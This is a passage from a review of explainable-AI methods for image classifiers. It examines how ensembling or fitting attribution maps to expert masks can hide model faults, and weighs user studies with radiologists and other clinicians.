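
One might expect this regression to learn a weight for each attribution method, but it works differently. As Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues describe the procedure, all the maps of one image form a single long list of numbers, and the whole mask is the outcome. In its standard form, the regression then predicts the following mask for a new image $x$:

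$$\hat M(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(x)\,M_i, \qquad c(x) = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}k(x)$$

Here, $M_1, \dots, M_n$ are the training masks, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $K$ contains the similarities between the training images' maps, and $k(x)$ contains the similarities between the new image's maps and those of each training image. The penalty $\lambda$ limits overfitting. The explanation is therefore a weighted sum of masks that people drew on other images, and the attribution maps only determine the weights.

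The fitted explanation therefore always gives a score of zero to a pixel outside every training mask, even if every attribution method ranks that pixel first. It cannot show a hospital's label in a corner that no radiologist marked, and it would also miss a tumour in an unusual place.

The formula probably also explains a bias that Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues noticed when they fitted twelve methods' maps to the outlines of objects in photographs. The fitted scores were highest in the centre of the image and close to zero near the edges. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a sum of the objects' outlines will be largest there.

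In the earlier comparison with averaging, this fit located objects only slightly better than the plain mean, which needs no masks, and was much less faithful. Its maps were also much more alike across classes than those of the average single method, with a random-logit score of 0.735 compared with 0.367. Because the masks contain only zeros and ones, the fitted explanation cannot represent evidence against a prediction.

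Hryniewska-Guzik, Longo and Biecek (2024), in *CNN-Based Explanation Ensembling for Dataset, Representation and Explanations Evaluation*, replaced the regression with a convolutional network. The network takes the maps as input and learns to reproduce the object's outline, using a loss that rewards overlap with the mask. They trained it on 80% of ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with outlined objects, and tested it on the rest. The maps came from six image classifiers, and the tests covered eleven classes.

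The best design processed each method's map separately before joining the results. Its average overlap with the correct outline (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.73 on training images and 0.60 on test images. Adding up the processed maps instead of joining them gave 0.41 on test images, and feeding all the maps into one shared encoder gave 0.33. Compared with the individual attribution methods, the fitted maps ranked first on location and near the top on pixel flipping.

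Two further results suggest that the network mostly learned to trace objects. It found the outline almost as well from seven attribution maps as from the original photograph, so the maps must have preserved much of the picture. When the team switched off one method at a time, losing guided backpropagation lowered the overlap by 0.096 and losing Guided Grad-CAM lowered it by 0.048, while no other method changed it by more than 0.014. These are the two methods that failed the weight-randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues. Fitting to outlines favours such maps because they show the object whatever the classifier has learned.

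The good pixel-flipping result does not rule this out. A photo classifier usually relies on the object, so a map that covers the object will look faithful. The result could be very different for a classifier that relies on the background.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues mainly propose their network as a diagnostic tool, which may be a better use for it. If the network cannot recover an object from the maps, the classifier may not have learned to recognise that object properly. Dining tables and grand pianos were the hardest classes to recover. The mismatch between map and mask is useful for diagnosis, but training a fitted explanation treats it as error and removes it.

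### Selecting scores by what people consider relevant

A milder approach keeps the original scores and changes how prominently the display shows them. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that people who explain something rarely list every cause and instead pick the ones that are useful to the listener.

In experiments by Lai and colleagues, participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of a language model that was right about 85% of the time. LIME highlighted the ten words with the highest scores in each review. The researchers asked people which words were relevant in ten sample reviews and trained a simple word classifier on their answers. For new reviews, the display greyed out any highlighted word that this classifier predicted to be irrelevant, such as "this" or "movie". The greyed words stayed visible,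 so a reader could still see that the model had used them.

The first study had 118 participants. One group saw the original highlights, a second group wrote down relevant words before starting, and a third group agreed or disagreed with the model's highlights. All participants then judged the same 20 reviews. Selecting highlights did not significantly change accuracy. Participants who had given input found the task more mentally demanding but also rated the model as more useful.

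People who criticised existing highlights identified about 52 relevant words on average, while people who wrote down their own listed 11, most of them positive. As a result, the display for the second group often greyed out useful words such as "best". A hospital that wants to know which measurements its physicians consider relevant would probably learn more by asking them to correct an explanation than by giving them a blank form.

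The second study, with 161 participants, used the majority opinion of the earlier critics, so nobody had to give input. Some participants judged a random sample of reviews, chosen so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| Random sample | Original highlights | Selective highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of participants | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
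| Agreed with the model when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Highlighted words that supported the correct answer when the model was wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |

The third row follows from the first two because half of the predictions were wrong. Nearly all the improvement came from cases where the model was wrong. Greying out irrelevant words meant that a larger share of the remaining highlights contradicted the wrong prediction, which may have helped readers notice the mistake.

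In normal use the benefit would be smaller, since the model is wrong far less often. If people behaved the same way with a model that is right 85% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. A parallel test with the 20 fixed reviews from the first study also found no improvement, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues blame the fixed sample, because two of its reviews had caused a large share of the mistakes. That is plausible, but the method still has one positive result and one null result.

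Anyone who reads English can judge whether a word in a film review matters, but Lai and colleagues note that the benefit may not carry over to tasks unfamiliar to the people giving input. They suggest asking domain experts instead. Even experts can be wrong about what predicts an outcome, though, and a display based on their views would then grey out features they could learn from.

Relevance is also only one possible rule for selecting scores. Lai and colleagues suggest highlighting features that people find surprising when the goal is to find errors, and features that the person can change when someone, such as a loan applicant, wants to reverse a refusal. An auditor and a physician would need opposite selections from the same scores. For example, a hospital label on an X-ray that would be greyed out when selecting by relevance would come first when selecting by surprise.

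### How a fitted explanation can hide a fault

The main objection to fitting explanations to experts' annotations is that it can remove the evidence an expert most needs. Suppose a network outputs 1 for pneumonia on an X-ray that also contains a hospital label. Covering the label lowers the output by 0.7, and covering the lung lowers it by 0.3, so the network relies mostly on the label. Attribution map A shows this reliance correctly, while map B puts 0.8 on the lung and 0.2 on the label. The expert's mask is 1 for the lung and 0 for the label.

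The table compares four explanations. Distance is each explanation's squared distance from the mask, and infidelity is calculated by removing one region at a time.

| Explanation | Lung | Label | Distance from mask | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Map B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Regression with unrestricted weights | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.49 |

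If the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, the best fit gives map B all the weight. Without these limits, the regression reproduces the mask exactly by giving map B a weight of 1.4 and map A a weight of −0.4. Subtracting map A, the only faithful map, removes the label from the explanation. In the table, explanations that are closer to the mask describe the network less accurately.

If the network had relied mostly on the lung, map B would have been faithful and fitting would have led to the right choice. But the fit can't be used to distinguish the two situations, because the mask contains no information about the network. Fitting would also remove the discrepancy that Rafferty and colleagues found between attribution maps and radiologists' markings, whether the maps or the network were at fault.

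Lai and colleagues reply that an explanation can help people without being perfectly faithful, and that selection is meant to prevent overload, not to deceive. They add that faithfulness may be critical when the stakes are high or when someone is looking for errors in the model. Their defence is reasonable for greyed-out words, which the reader can still see, but weaker for a fitted map, which replaces the original scores. A radiologist who only wants to know where the disease is would be better served by a network trained to outline it, since nobody would mistake the outline for an explanation of how the model reached its diagnosis.

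A team that still wants to fit explanations to masks can take several precautions.

The first is to fit only methods that have passed a faithfulness test on the actual model. In the example, a limit of 0.1 on infidelity would exclude map B and leave map A unchanged. This protects a weighted average with non-negative weights, which cannot remove a region that every member highlights, but kernel ridge regression would still give the label a score of zero if no training mask covers it.

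Adding faithfulness to the fitting target is less reliable. The program by Decker and colleagues could minimise both the distance from the mask and the infidelity. If the two counted equally, map A would get only about 7% of the weight in the example. Infidelity would have to count 3.6 times as much as distance for map A to get half the weight.

The display should also report faithfulness next to plausibility and show which attributions the fit reduced. For a fit that selects map B, it could show that the two original maps assign an average of 0.45 to the label and the fitted map assigns 0.20. On an image, a second layer could mark every region that lost a large part of its score. Experts would then see that the original methods had highlighted the label, even if they prefer the cleaner map for daily work.

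Finally, the team can test the procedure on a model with a planted fault. It adds a small marker to the training X-rays of patients with pneumonia, trains a copy of the network, and confirms that the copy's output falls when the marker is removed. It then fits the explanation to the usual expert masks and checks whether the marker still gets a high score. Hryniewska-Guzik and her co-authors used ordinary photographs without planted faults in both comparisons, so their results cannot show how a fitted explanation would do on this test.

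### Training the model to use expert regions

If the network relies on the label, one can also try to change the network through explanation-guided training, which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model's attribution map falls outside the expert mask. This changes how the model makes predictions as well as how the explanation looks, so an improved map may reflect an improvement in the model.

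Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, tested this on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. Their loss was

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{exp}}, \qquad L_{\text{exp}} = 1 - \frac{\text{salient pixels inside the boxes}}{\text{all salient pixels}}$$

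$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong diagnoses, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance, and the salient pixels are the top half of the Grad-CAM map. They trained 224 networks, covering seven diseases, eight versions of the loss and four values of $\alpha$.

Guidance reduced accuracy only slightly. In the detailed example, which concerned fluid around the lungs, peak accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Across all diseases, the median accuracy stayed stable as $\alpha$ rose, but the mean fell slightly and the results varied more, so strong guidance harmed some of the networks.

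With stronger guidance, a larger share of the maps' total score fell inside the boxes, but the maps touched fewer of the boxes. The share of salient pixels inside the boxes also fell, even though $L_{\text{exp}}$ rewards that share. One possible reason is that the formula treats each pixel as either salient or not, so its value changes in jumps, like the ranks in the loss by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The paper describes no smooth approximation.

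More importantly, Faruqui and Dubey measured which regions the maps highlighted but did not test what the networks relied on. Each cell in the last layer of a deep image network receives information from a large part of the image, so a network could learn to produce high Grad-CAM scores over the lung while the cells there still carried information about a label in the corner. Ruling this out would require covering or swapping the labels and checking that the guided network's predictions stay the same.

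Poor masks can make guided training harmful. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of masks on four collections of photographs. These included the general-purpose model Segment Anything and the brightness of each pixel, which has little to do with what the picture shows. Their own method, ALIGN, trains a second network to find a region that is enough for a confident correct prediction, while the rest of the image is not. It then trains the classifier to match that region, and alternates between the two steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

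| Source of the masks | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance by masks | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| Segment Anything | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Pixel brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| ALIGN's learned masks | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

Masks from Segment Anything lowered accuracy on all four datasets, although the paper's text says they helped. ALIGN did better than no guidance on three of the four. But on VOC2007, masks based on pixel brightness did just as well as ALIGN, so a gain in accuracy is not good evidence that the masks were sensible.

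Masks can also be too narrow. Hong and colleagues prove that the best predictor that uses only some of the relevant features can never have a lower expected error than the best predictor that uses all of them. If radiologists mark only the fluid around a lung, but heart size also helps predict the diagnosis, guiding the model towards the marked area may reduce its accuracy. Experts should therefore mark everything that could legitimately matter.

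Testing a model on data from a different source is a better way to tell whether it has stopped using shortcuts, because a label or background in the image that predicts the answer in one place often doesn't elsewhere. Hong and colleagues trained on each collection of photographs and tested on the other three. ALIGN beat ordinary training in eight of the twelve combinations. On Caltech101, it reached 96.6% after training on LabelMe, compared with 90.0% for ordinary training, but only 65.8% after training on SUN09, compared with 73.4%. A hospital could run the same kind of test with X-rays from another hospital whose labels look different.

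## Studies that showed combined explanations to experts

Infidelity scores and overlap with an expert mask cannot show whether a combined explanation helps an expert more than a single one. Testing this requires showing both to experts, which few researchers have done. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 studies, from a May 2024 search of five databases, in which people evaluated explanations from a working healthcare model. The system used one explanation method in 55 of these studies and several together in 23. Only four studies compared methods.

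Systems with several methods often pair different kinds of information, such as feature scores and examples of similar cases. If users like such a system, researchers cannot tell which part they liked. Another weakness is what the studies measured. The review lists 29 studies that measured trust and 23 that measured how well users did the task, but only one that measured whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning, so an unfaithful explanation could do well in nearly all of them.

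Combined explanations are also rare in technical work. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a scoping review, counted 305 studies that explained a model after training it. Thirteen of them (4.3%) combined two or more types of explanation.

### Pneumonia X-rays

Zou and colleagues used a regression to predict an expert mask from SHAP and Grad-CAM++ maps. Three radiologists compared the result with LIME, SHAP, a plain saliency map, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. They trusted the combination most, with a mean vote of 70.2%.

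The highlights overlapped modestly with the regions that the radiologists considered relevant. On average, 52% of the highlighted area lay inside those regions, and the highlights covered 57% of the regions' area. The shared area divided by the combined area averaged 0.36.

Zou and colleagues also measured how the model's decision and confidence changed without the highlighted area. The combination scored 0.72 for decisions and 0.24 for confidence, which they describe as comparable with the other methods' results. The combination was therefore not clearly more faithful to the model, although the radiologists trusted it more.

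A map fitted to expert masks should look right to radiologists, so their vote may mostly reflect plausibility. The effect of merging also can't be separated from the effect of fitting, because the radiologists didn't see the same regression applied to SHAP alone and to Grad-CAM++ alone.

### Muscle scans

In *Assessing the Value of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Frasson, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail what radiologists did with merged maps. They trained two networks to recognise distal myopathies, rare muscle diseases whose early signs are easy to miss on a scan. The data came from seven patients and six healthy people.

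Their ensemble combined SHAP, two variants of Grad-CAM called Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM, and a new form of occlusion. The team averaged each map within blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, removed negative values and scaled the rest to between 0 and 1. It then tried three rules for choosing which blocks to highlight:

- The average rule keeps a block if its mean score across the maps is above 0.5.
- The intersection rule keeps a block if it scores above 0.2 in every map.
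- The high-score rule keeps a block if it scores above 0.7 in all the maps, or in all but one.

The following invented scores show how the rules differ.

| Scores in the four maps | Average | Intersection | High-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.10 | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |

The intersection rule removes a block if one map scores it low, even when the other three score it highly. It also keeps blocks that every map scores fairly low. Frasson and colleagues liken the average rule to majority voting, but two maps that score a block at 1 can raise its average above the threshold even if the other two score it at only 0.1.

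The occlusion method covers patches of the scan and highlights only those that change the predicted class when covered. Even with patches of 200 by 200 pixels on an image of 224 by 224, it returned a blank map for 81 of the 171 images that the smaller network classified as diseased. The ensemble left out blank maps, so for many images it combined only SHAP and two variants of Grad-CAM. Under the high-score rule, the two variants could then highlight a block that SHAP did not.

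An early version of the ensemble also included the original Grad-CAM. The team dropped it based on how the maps looked, because its broad highlights diluted the more focused maps. When radiologists later voted, however, Grad-CAM and SHAP were among the methods they chose most often.

Six residents with one to three years of experience and one specialist with nine years diagnosed a set of scans, apparently ten each, since every accuracy figure is a multiple of 10%. They chose an explanation for each scan and rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on usefulness, size of the highlighted region, ease of interpretation and reliability.

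The seven radiologists voted slightly more often for single methods than for combinations. However, if they could choose among all five single methods and three combinations, random choices would have given the single methods 62.5% of the votes, so a slight majority is weak evidence that they preferred single methods. At most three radiologists chose the same explanation for any scan, and for one scan all seven chose different ones.

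Experts rated combinations as more reliable than the single methods as a group, which included the often blank occlusion maps, although most ratings in the study were neutral or low. The best single method, SHAP, did as well as the best combination, the average rule. Both had a median usefulness rating of 4, the highest in the study, and reliability ratings spread evenly around neutral.

In five cases, a radiologist made a wrong diagnosis, the network suggested the right one, and the radiologist kept the wrong one after seeing the explanations. All five cases must have involved residents, because the specialist made no errors. These cases don't establish whether a combined map persuades better or worse than a single one. If each radiologist saw ten scans, the group made 12 errors, so the network offered no correct alternative for the other seven. Residents who had seen the network make mistakes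 had some reason to distrust it.

Frasson and colleagues conclude that experienced radiologists prefer focused maps and see more diagnostic value in combinations, while beginners prefer broad highlights. But all the evidence about experienced radiologists comes from the one specialist, whose preference for combinations was slight. With one person, it is impossible to separate the effect of experience from personal taste. For example, one of the residents strongly favoured SHAP, but that does not show that radiologists with three years of experience generally do. The paper lists the single specialist as a limitation.

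The network's errors were all healthy scans classified as diseased, often with a lot of fat under the skin. The most useful finding about the network came from a simpler method, in which the team covered parts of the scans and recorded the change in probability. The results suggested that the network mistakes the normal fat under the skin for fat that has replaced muscle. The study did not test whether radiologists could detect this fault from the merged maps.

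### Photographs of pale skin patches

In *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning for Differentiating Vitiligo and Postinflammatory Hypopigmentation*, Alzu'bi, Al Khateeb and colleagues (2026) merged attribution maps for a network that distinguishes two causes of pale skin. Vitiligo is an autoimmune loss of pigment cells, and postinflammatory hypopigmentation follows inflammation or injury. The network classified 94.9% of 332 photographs correctly in cross-validation.

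The team took absolute values of the Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps, scaled these and the Grad-CAM maps to between 0 and 1, and averaged all three with equal weights. Reviewers then sorted the maps for 66 photographs into four groups.

| What the maps showed | Photographs |
|---|---|
| All three methods highlighted the same part of the lesion | 36 |
| One method failed, but the other two and the average located the lesion | 25 |
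| The methods highlighted different aspects, such as the border and the interior | 4 |
| All three methods were noisy or inconsistent, and so was the average | 1 |

Alzu'bi and colleagues count the first three groups as successes and report clinically meaningful explanations for 65 of the 66 photographs, or 98.5%. That figure is weak evidence for the value of merging. In the first group, any one of the three methods would have been enough. In the second, averaging removed the risk of choosing the one method that failed, but either of the other two would also have located the lesion. Only the four photographs in the third group suggest that the average contained something no single map did.

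The paper does not report how often each method failed, but the table limits how many lesions the best single method could have missed. If three methods have 25 failures between them, at least one failed no more than eight times. If the third group counts as successes, the best single method located the lesion in 57 to 65 of the 66 photographs. The average located it in zero to eight more photographs than that method did.

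The paper describes the review as manual but does not identify the reviewers. Dermatologists had verified the diagnoses, but Alzu'bi and colleagues leave a formal assessment of the maps by dermatologists to future work. They did not measure clinicians' decisions, so the claim that the maps may support dermatologists is still a prediction. They recommend prospective studies of diagnostic accuracy, confidence and workflow.

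The reviewers also judged a map good if it highlighted the lesion, which tests plausibility. All the vitiligo photographs came from one hospital, while some of the others came from public websites, so the network might have learned differences in cameras or backgrounds. Alzu'bi and colleagues take the highlighted lesions as evidence against this. But if only one method had shown that the network relied on the background, the reviewers could have counted that method as a failure.

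### Showing several methods side by side

A team can also show several explanations without merging them, which keeps any disagreement visible but gives the expert more to read.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if people see explanations in sequence or together. The participants were ten beginners and ten experts in machine learning. All used DashAI, a program for training models without writing code, to examine a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Half of each group generated and read three explanations one after another, and the other half read all three together.

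The explanations were a partial dependence plot, permutation importance and KernelSHAP. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two arrangements (U = 38, p = 0.38). The U statistic pairs each participant in one group with each participant in the other and counts how often the first gave the higher rating, with ties counted as half. Ten people per group make 100 pairs, so a U of 50 would mean no difference. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference for either arrangement.

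The satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret. Participants agreed most strongly that the explanations were useful for their goals and that they showed how accurate the model was. But none of the three explanations gives a model's accuracy, although permutation importance shows how far performance drops when one feature is shuffled. Participants may therefore have been satisfied without understanding what they saw. Beginners tended to give higher ratings than experts, who more often found the explanations incomplete or lacking in detail, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.082).

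The study provides even less evidence about disagreement between attribution methods, because only KernelSHAP explained individual predictions. Partial dependence plots and permutation importance described the model's behaviour over many customers. The participants were not specialists in customer retention, and nobody measured whether the explanations improved their decisions.

In *EXMOS* (2024), healthcare experts used explanations to adjust the training data of a diabetes model. Those who saw a hybrid display with several types of explanation kept the pointer over it significantly longer. The paper concludes that such a mixture can overwhelm users at first, but they may also have hovered longer because they were interested or had more to look at. The experts found explanations of the training data more useful than overall feature importance, because they preferred their own knowledge to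 an algorithm's estimate of which features mattered.

The interface in *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) is meant to make disagreement between attribution methods easy to see. It explains random forests, which combine many decision trees, by showing the results of three methods side by side. These are KernelSHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models. Each method has a heat map with a row for every feature and a column for every range of values. The colour shows the average attribution score of the cases in that range, and a square shows how many of the forest's if-then rules involve that range. Users look for places where the colours differ between methods or don't match the squares.

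On the German Credit data, all three attribution methods agreed about "other installment plans", but the rules indicated the opposite. Such a conflict isn't necessarily an error, because a feature can appear in many rules that apply to very few cases, which gives it a large square but a small average score.

KernelSHAP's scores were also often close to neutral where TreeSHAP and LIME gave clear scores. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the developers should follow Sarpong and Commey's protocol before an expert tries to explain the difference through the subject matter.

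Kathirgamanathan and colleagues interviewed two visualisation experts and a meteorologist, one at a time, while they used the tool. The model predicted whether ice in clouds appeared in a weather simulation, in real observations or in both. All three said they could identify the features behind a prediction and that the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who knew less about explanation methods, found it harder to relate the rules to the attribution scores.

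These interviews were a first check of the design. They did not compare the tool with another display, and the specialists only predicted whether they would trust the model; the team did not measure their trust. The tool has no numerical measure of agreement, so users judge it by eye. The last step of the proposed workflow, in which experts use the conflicts to improve the data, the rules or the choice of method, remains untested. So does a tab for comparing classes, which the team added after the interviews.

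The interviews also hardly tested how an expert deals with attribution methods that contradict each other, because the three methods agreed closely on the weather data. A physician would face a different task, because the heat maps show averages over many cases and a physician needs the scores for one patient.

### Studies outside medicine

In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) showed experts attributions that disagreed. They used LIME and SHAP to explain neural networks that predict how students will do in online courses, and interviewed 26 university educators about the results for two pairs of courses. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, adds that the two methods disagreed about the important features for every course examined.

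The 26 educators did not agree on which explanations were most trustworthy, just as the radiologists chose different maps for the same scan. Such disagreement gives a team little help in selecting a method. If a university had asked only three of the educators, the method they favored might have depended on which three it asked. The study also did not offer the educators a merged explanation, so we don't know whether they would have preferred one.

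Studies in other fields also use small expert panels and ratings of acceptance. The review *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists a 2023 evaluation by Jmoona and colleagues in which nine air traffic controllers assessed the acceptability and usability of LIME, SHAP and DALEX, a software package for explaining models.

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) offers the clearest sign that conflicting explanations can improve how people use a model, though it did not combine attribution methods. Participants were asked to identify deceptive reviews. Some saw an explanation for one model's prediction alongside one from another model that predicted the opposite. This reduced their overreliance on the first model's predictions without lowering their overall accuracy.

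In the experiment by Reingold and colleagues, the second explanation supported a different answer, which gave people a reason to question the first explanation. Showing SHAP next to Grad-CAM may not have the same effect, because two attribution methods applied to one model explain the same prediction. If they differ on lactate, a physician learns that the reasons for the prediction are uncertain, but gets no argument against a sepsis diagnosis.

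## Testing whether an explanation helps an expert

To find out whether an explanation helps experts, a team has to compare how well the experts work with and without it. Automatic scores and trust questionnaires cost much less, but neither is a good substitute.

### Automatic scores and human performance

In an early comparison, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to accept or reject an image classifier's labels for photographs of everyday objects or dog breeds. The researchers had fooled the classifier on a third of the images by making tiny changes to them. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most participants also saw one kind of explanation. One such explanation, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the pixels that do most to raise the class score. Another, the "conspicuous object" map,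 came from a separate program that outlines the main object and ignores the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, everyday objects | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People did about as well with the conspicuous-object map as with Grad-CAM, even though the map contained no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, which few participants knew well, people were significantly less accurate with Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with the classifier's confidence alone.

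Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether three automatic scores could predict which images people would do well on. Each score measures how well a map matches a box someone drew around the object. For Grad-CAM on everyday objects, the scores' correlations with human accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. In all other cases, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

This weakness may be partly due to the experiment. Some images had as few as two viewers per explanation, which makes the accuracy figures noisy and weakens any correlation. The comparison also covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the three scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. But Müller's review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), cites four papers in which faithfulness scores also diverged from the results of tests with people.

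### What clinical studies have measured

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025. The median study had ten participants, so the panels of three and seven radiologists in the previous section were not unusually small. The table covers only the studies that measured an outcome directly.

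| Outcome | Studies | Reported a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The figure for decisions is too favourable to explanations, because some studies credit them with a gain that came from the AI's advice. In a trial by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), for example, 35 neurosurgeons each assessed 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues point this out, but their tally counts the trial as positive based on the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%.

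The trial doesn't rule out an effect from the maps. If every surgeon assessed every scan, there were 875 decisions per condition. Treating these as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the maps' effect of roughly −2 to +4 percentage points. The true interval is probably narrower, because the same surgeons assessed the same scans in each condition. The surgeons also completed the conditions in sequence, so some of the small gain could come from assessing the scans again.

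When surgeons changed a decision because of an explanation, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. It was more often for the better, which fits the slight rise in accuracy. But average accuracy doesn't show the harm done when a heat map leads a surgeon to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Other careful studies in the review also had discouraging results for attribution maps. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps for patients with suspected COVID-19 and did not change their diagnoses. Among 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate and had no effect on trust. In another study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output, so even a questionnaire about understanding can mislead.

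Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations by example, including counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the model's prediction. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 people rated counterfactuals above LIME and another attribution method. It was the only study in the review that both randomly assigned participants to separate groups and calculated its sample size in advance. But the participants were not medical experts, and the advantage was mostly in trust, satisfaction and understanding.

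### Why the test needs cases with wrong advice

An explanation can raise accuracy simply by making people more likely to agree with the AI. Suppose that clinicians with no explanation accept 85% of the AI's correct suggestions and reject 50% of its wrong ones. With a persuasive attribution map, they accept 90% of the correct suggestions and reject only 30% of the wrong ones. They now catch fewer errors, but their overall accuracy can still rise if the AI is right often enough.

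| Share of correct AI suggestions | Accuracy without map | Accuracy with map |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| 70% | 74.5% | 72.0% |

A test that used only correct suggestions would show a gain of five points but none of the harm from wrong ones. The experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians found that clinical explanations made them follow advice more closely, but it left open whether this did harm when the advice was wrong. A team should therefore report results separately for right and wrong advice. It can then weight them by the model's real error rate to estimate the effect in daily use.

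Few studies test whether an explanation helps an expert. In one study of ten clinicians, compliance with the AI was 86%. Ud Din and colleagues describe this figure in one place as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases and in another as compliance across all explanation formats, so it is unclear what it measures. They also discuss a larger experiment, which they did not count because people had designed its explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps, with or without added numbers, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions.

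*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) varied the correctness of both the advice and the explanation. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays for which an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia. The suggestion came alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both, and each participant saw 20 X-rays of each kind. The suggestions were correct 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. They judged the explanations against the patient's X-ray, so their ratings do not measure faithfulness to the model.

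Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map. A text can accurately describe a real shadow on the lung and still support the wrong diagnosis. Text with relatively correct content made participants 10.1 points more likely to accept wrong advice than no explanation did.

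Text and maps together worked best when right advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, although the paper elsewhere reports a gain of 4.3. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A hospital cannot select only the helpful cases, because it does not know in advance which advice is wrong.

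On average, participants ranked text explanations first, even though these misled them most. They ranked maps last, below having no explanation. They also estimated that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, though both were equally accurate.

The experiment combined a map with a text, which give different kinds of information, so it can't show whether merging several attribution maps would help. Its design would be a good way to test that, though.

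### Tasks in which saliency maps helped

Whether a saliency map helps people depends heavily on what they have to do with it. Of the 68 studies that Müller reviewed, 47 compared giving people a saliency map with giving them no explanation. In at least one condition, about 55% of these found a benefit, 30% found a negative effect and 70% found no effect.

Maps helped most consistently when people looked for faults in a model. They made people more likely to notice that a classifier relied on a misleading feature. In one study, however, people could not always tell from the maps whether a classifier was using the content of the image or its caption. The maps were less useful for faults that do not change which parts of an image a model uses, such as wrongly labelled training images. Even when the maps helped, some people stopped searching after finding one apparent problem, or misjudged which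 features mattered.

When shown as feedback during training, maps also helped people learn to tell apart similar categories, such as bird species. In these tasks, the learner mainly needs to know where to look. Maps did not help people understand why a classifier confused two similar species of fox, because the map looked much the same whichever species the classifier chose.

Müller found no convincing evidence that saliency maps make people better at classifying images with an AI's help, whether the images are easy photographs or medical scans. Experts who used sonar images to find mines did not become more accurate either. An auditor checking whether an X-ray model relies on a hospital label therefore has better reason to use a saliency map than a radiologist who wants a more accurate diagnosis. However, the evidence on experts is thin, since only about 9% of the studies tested specialists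 in the subject of the images.

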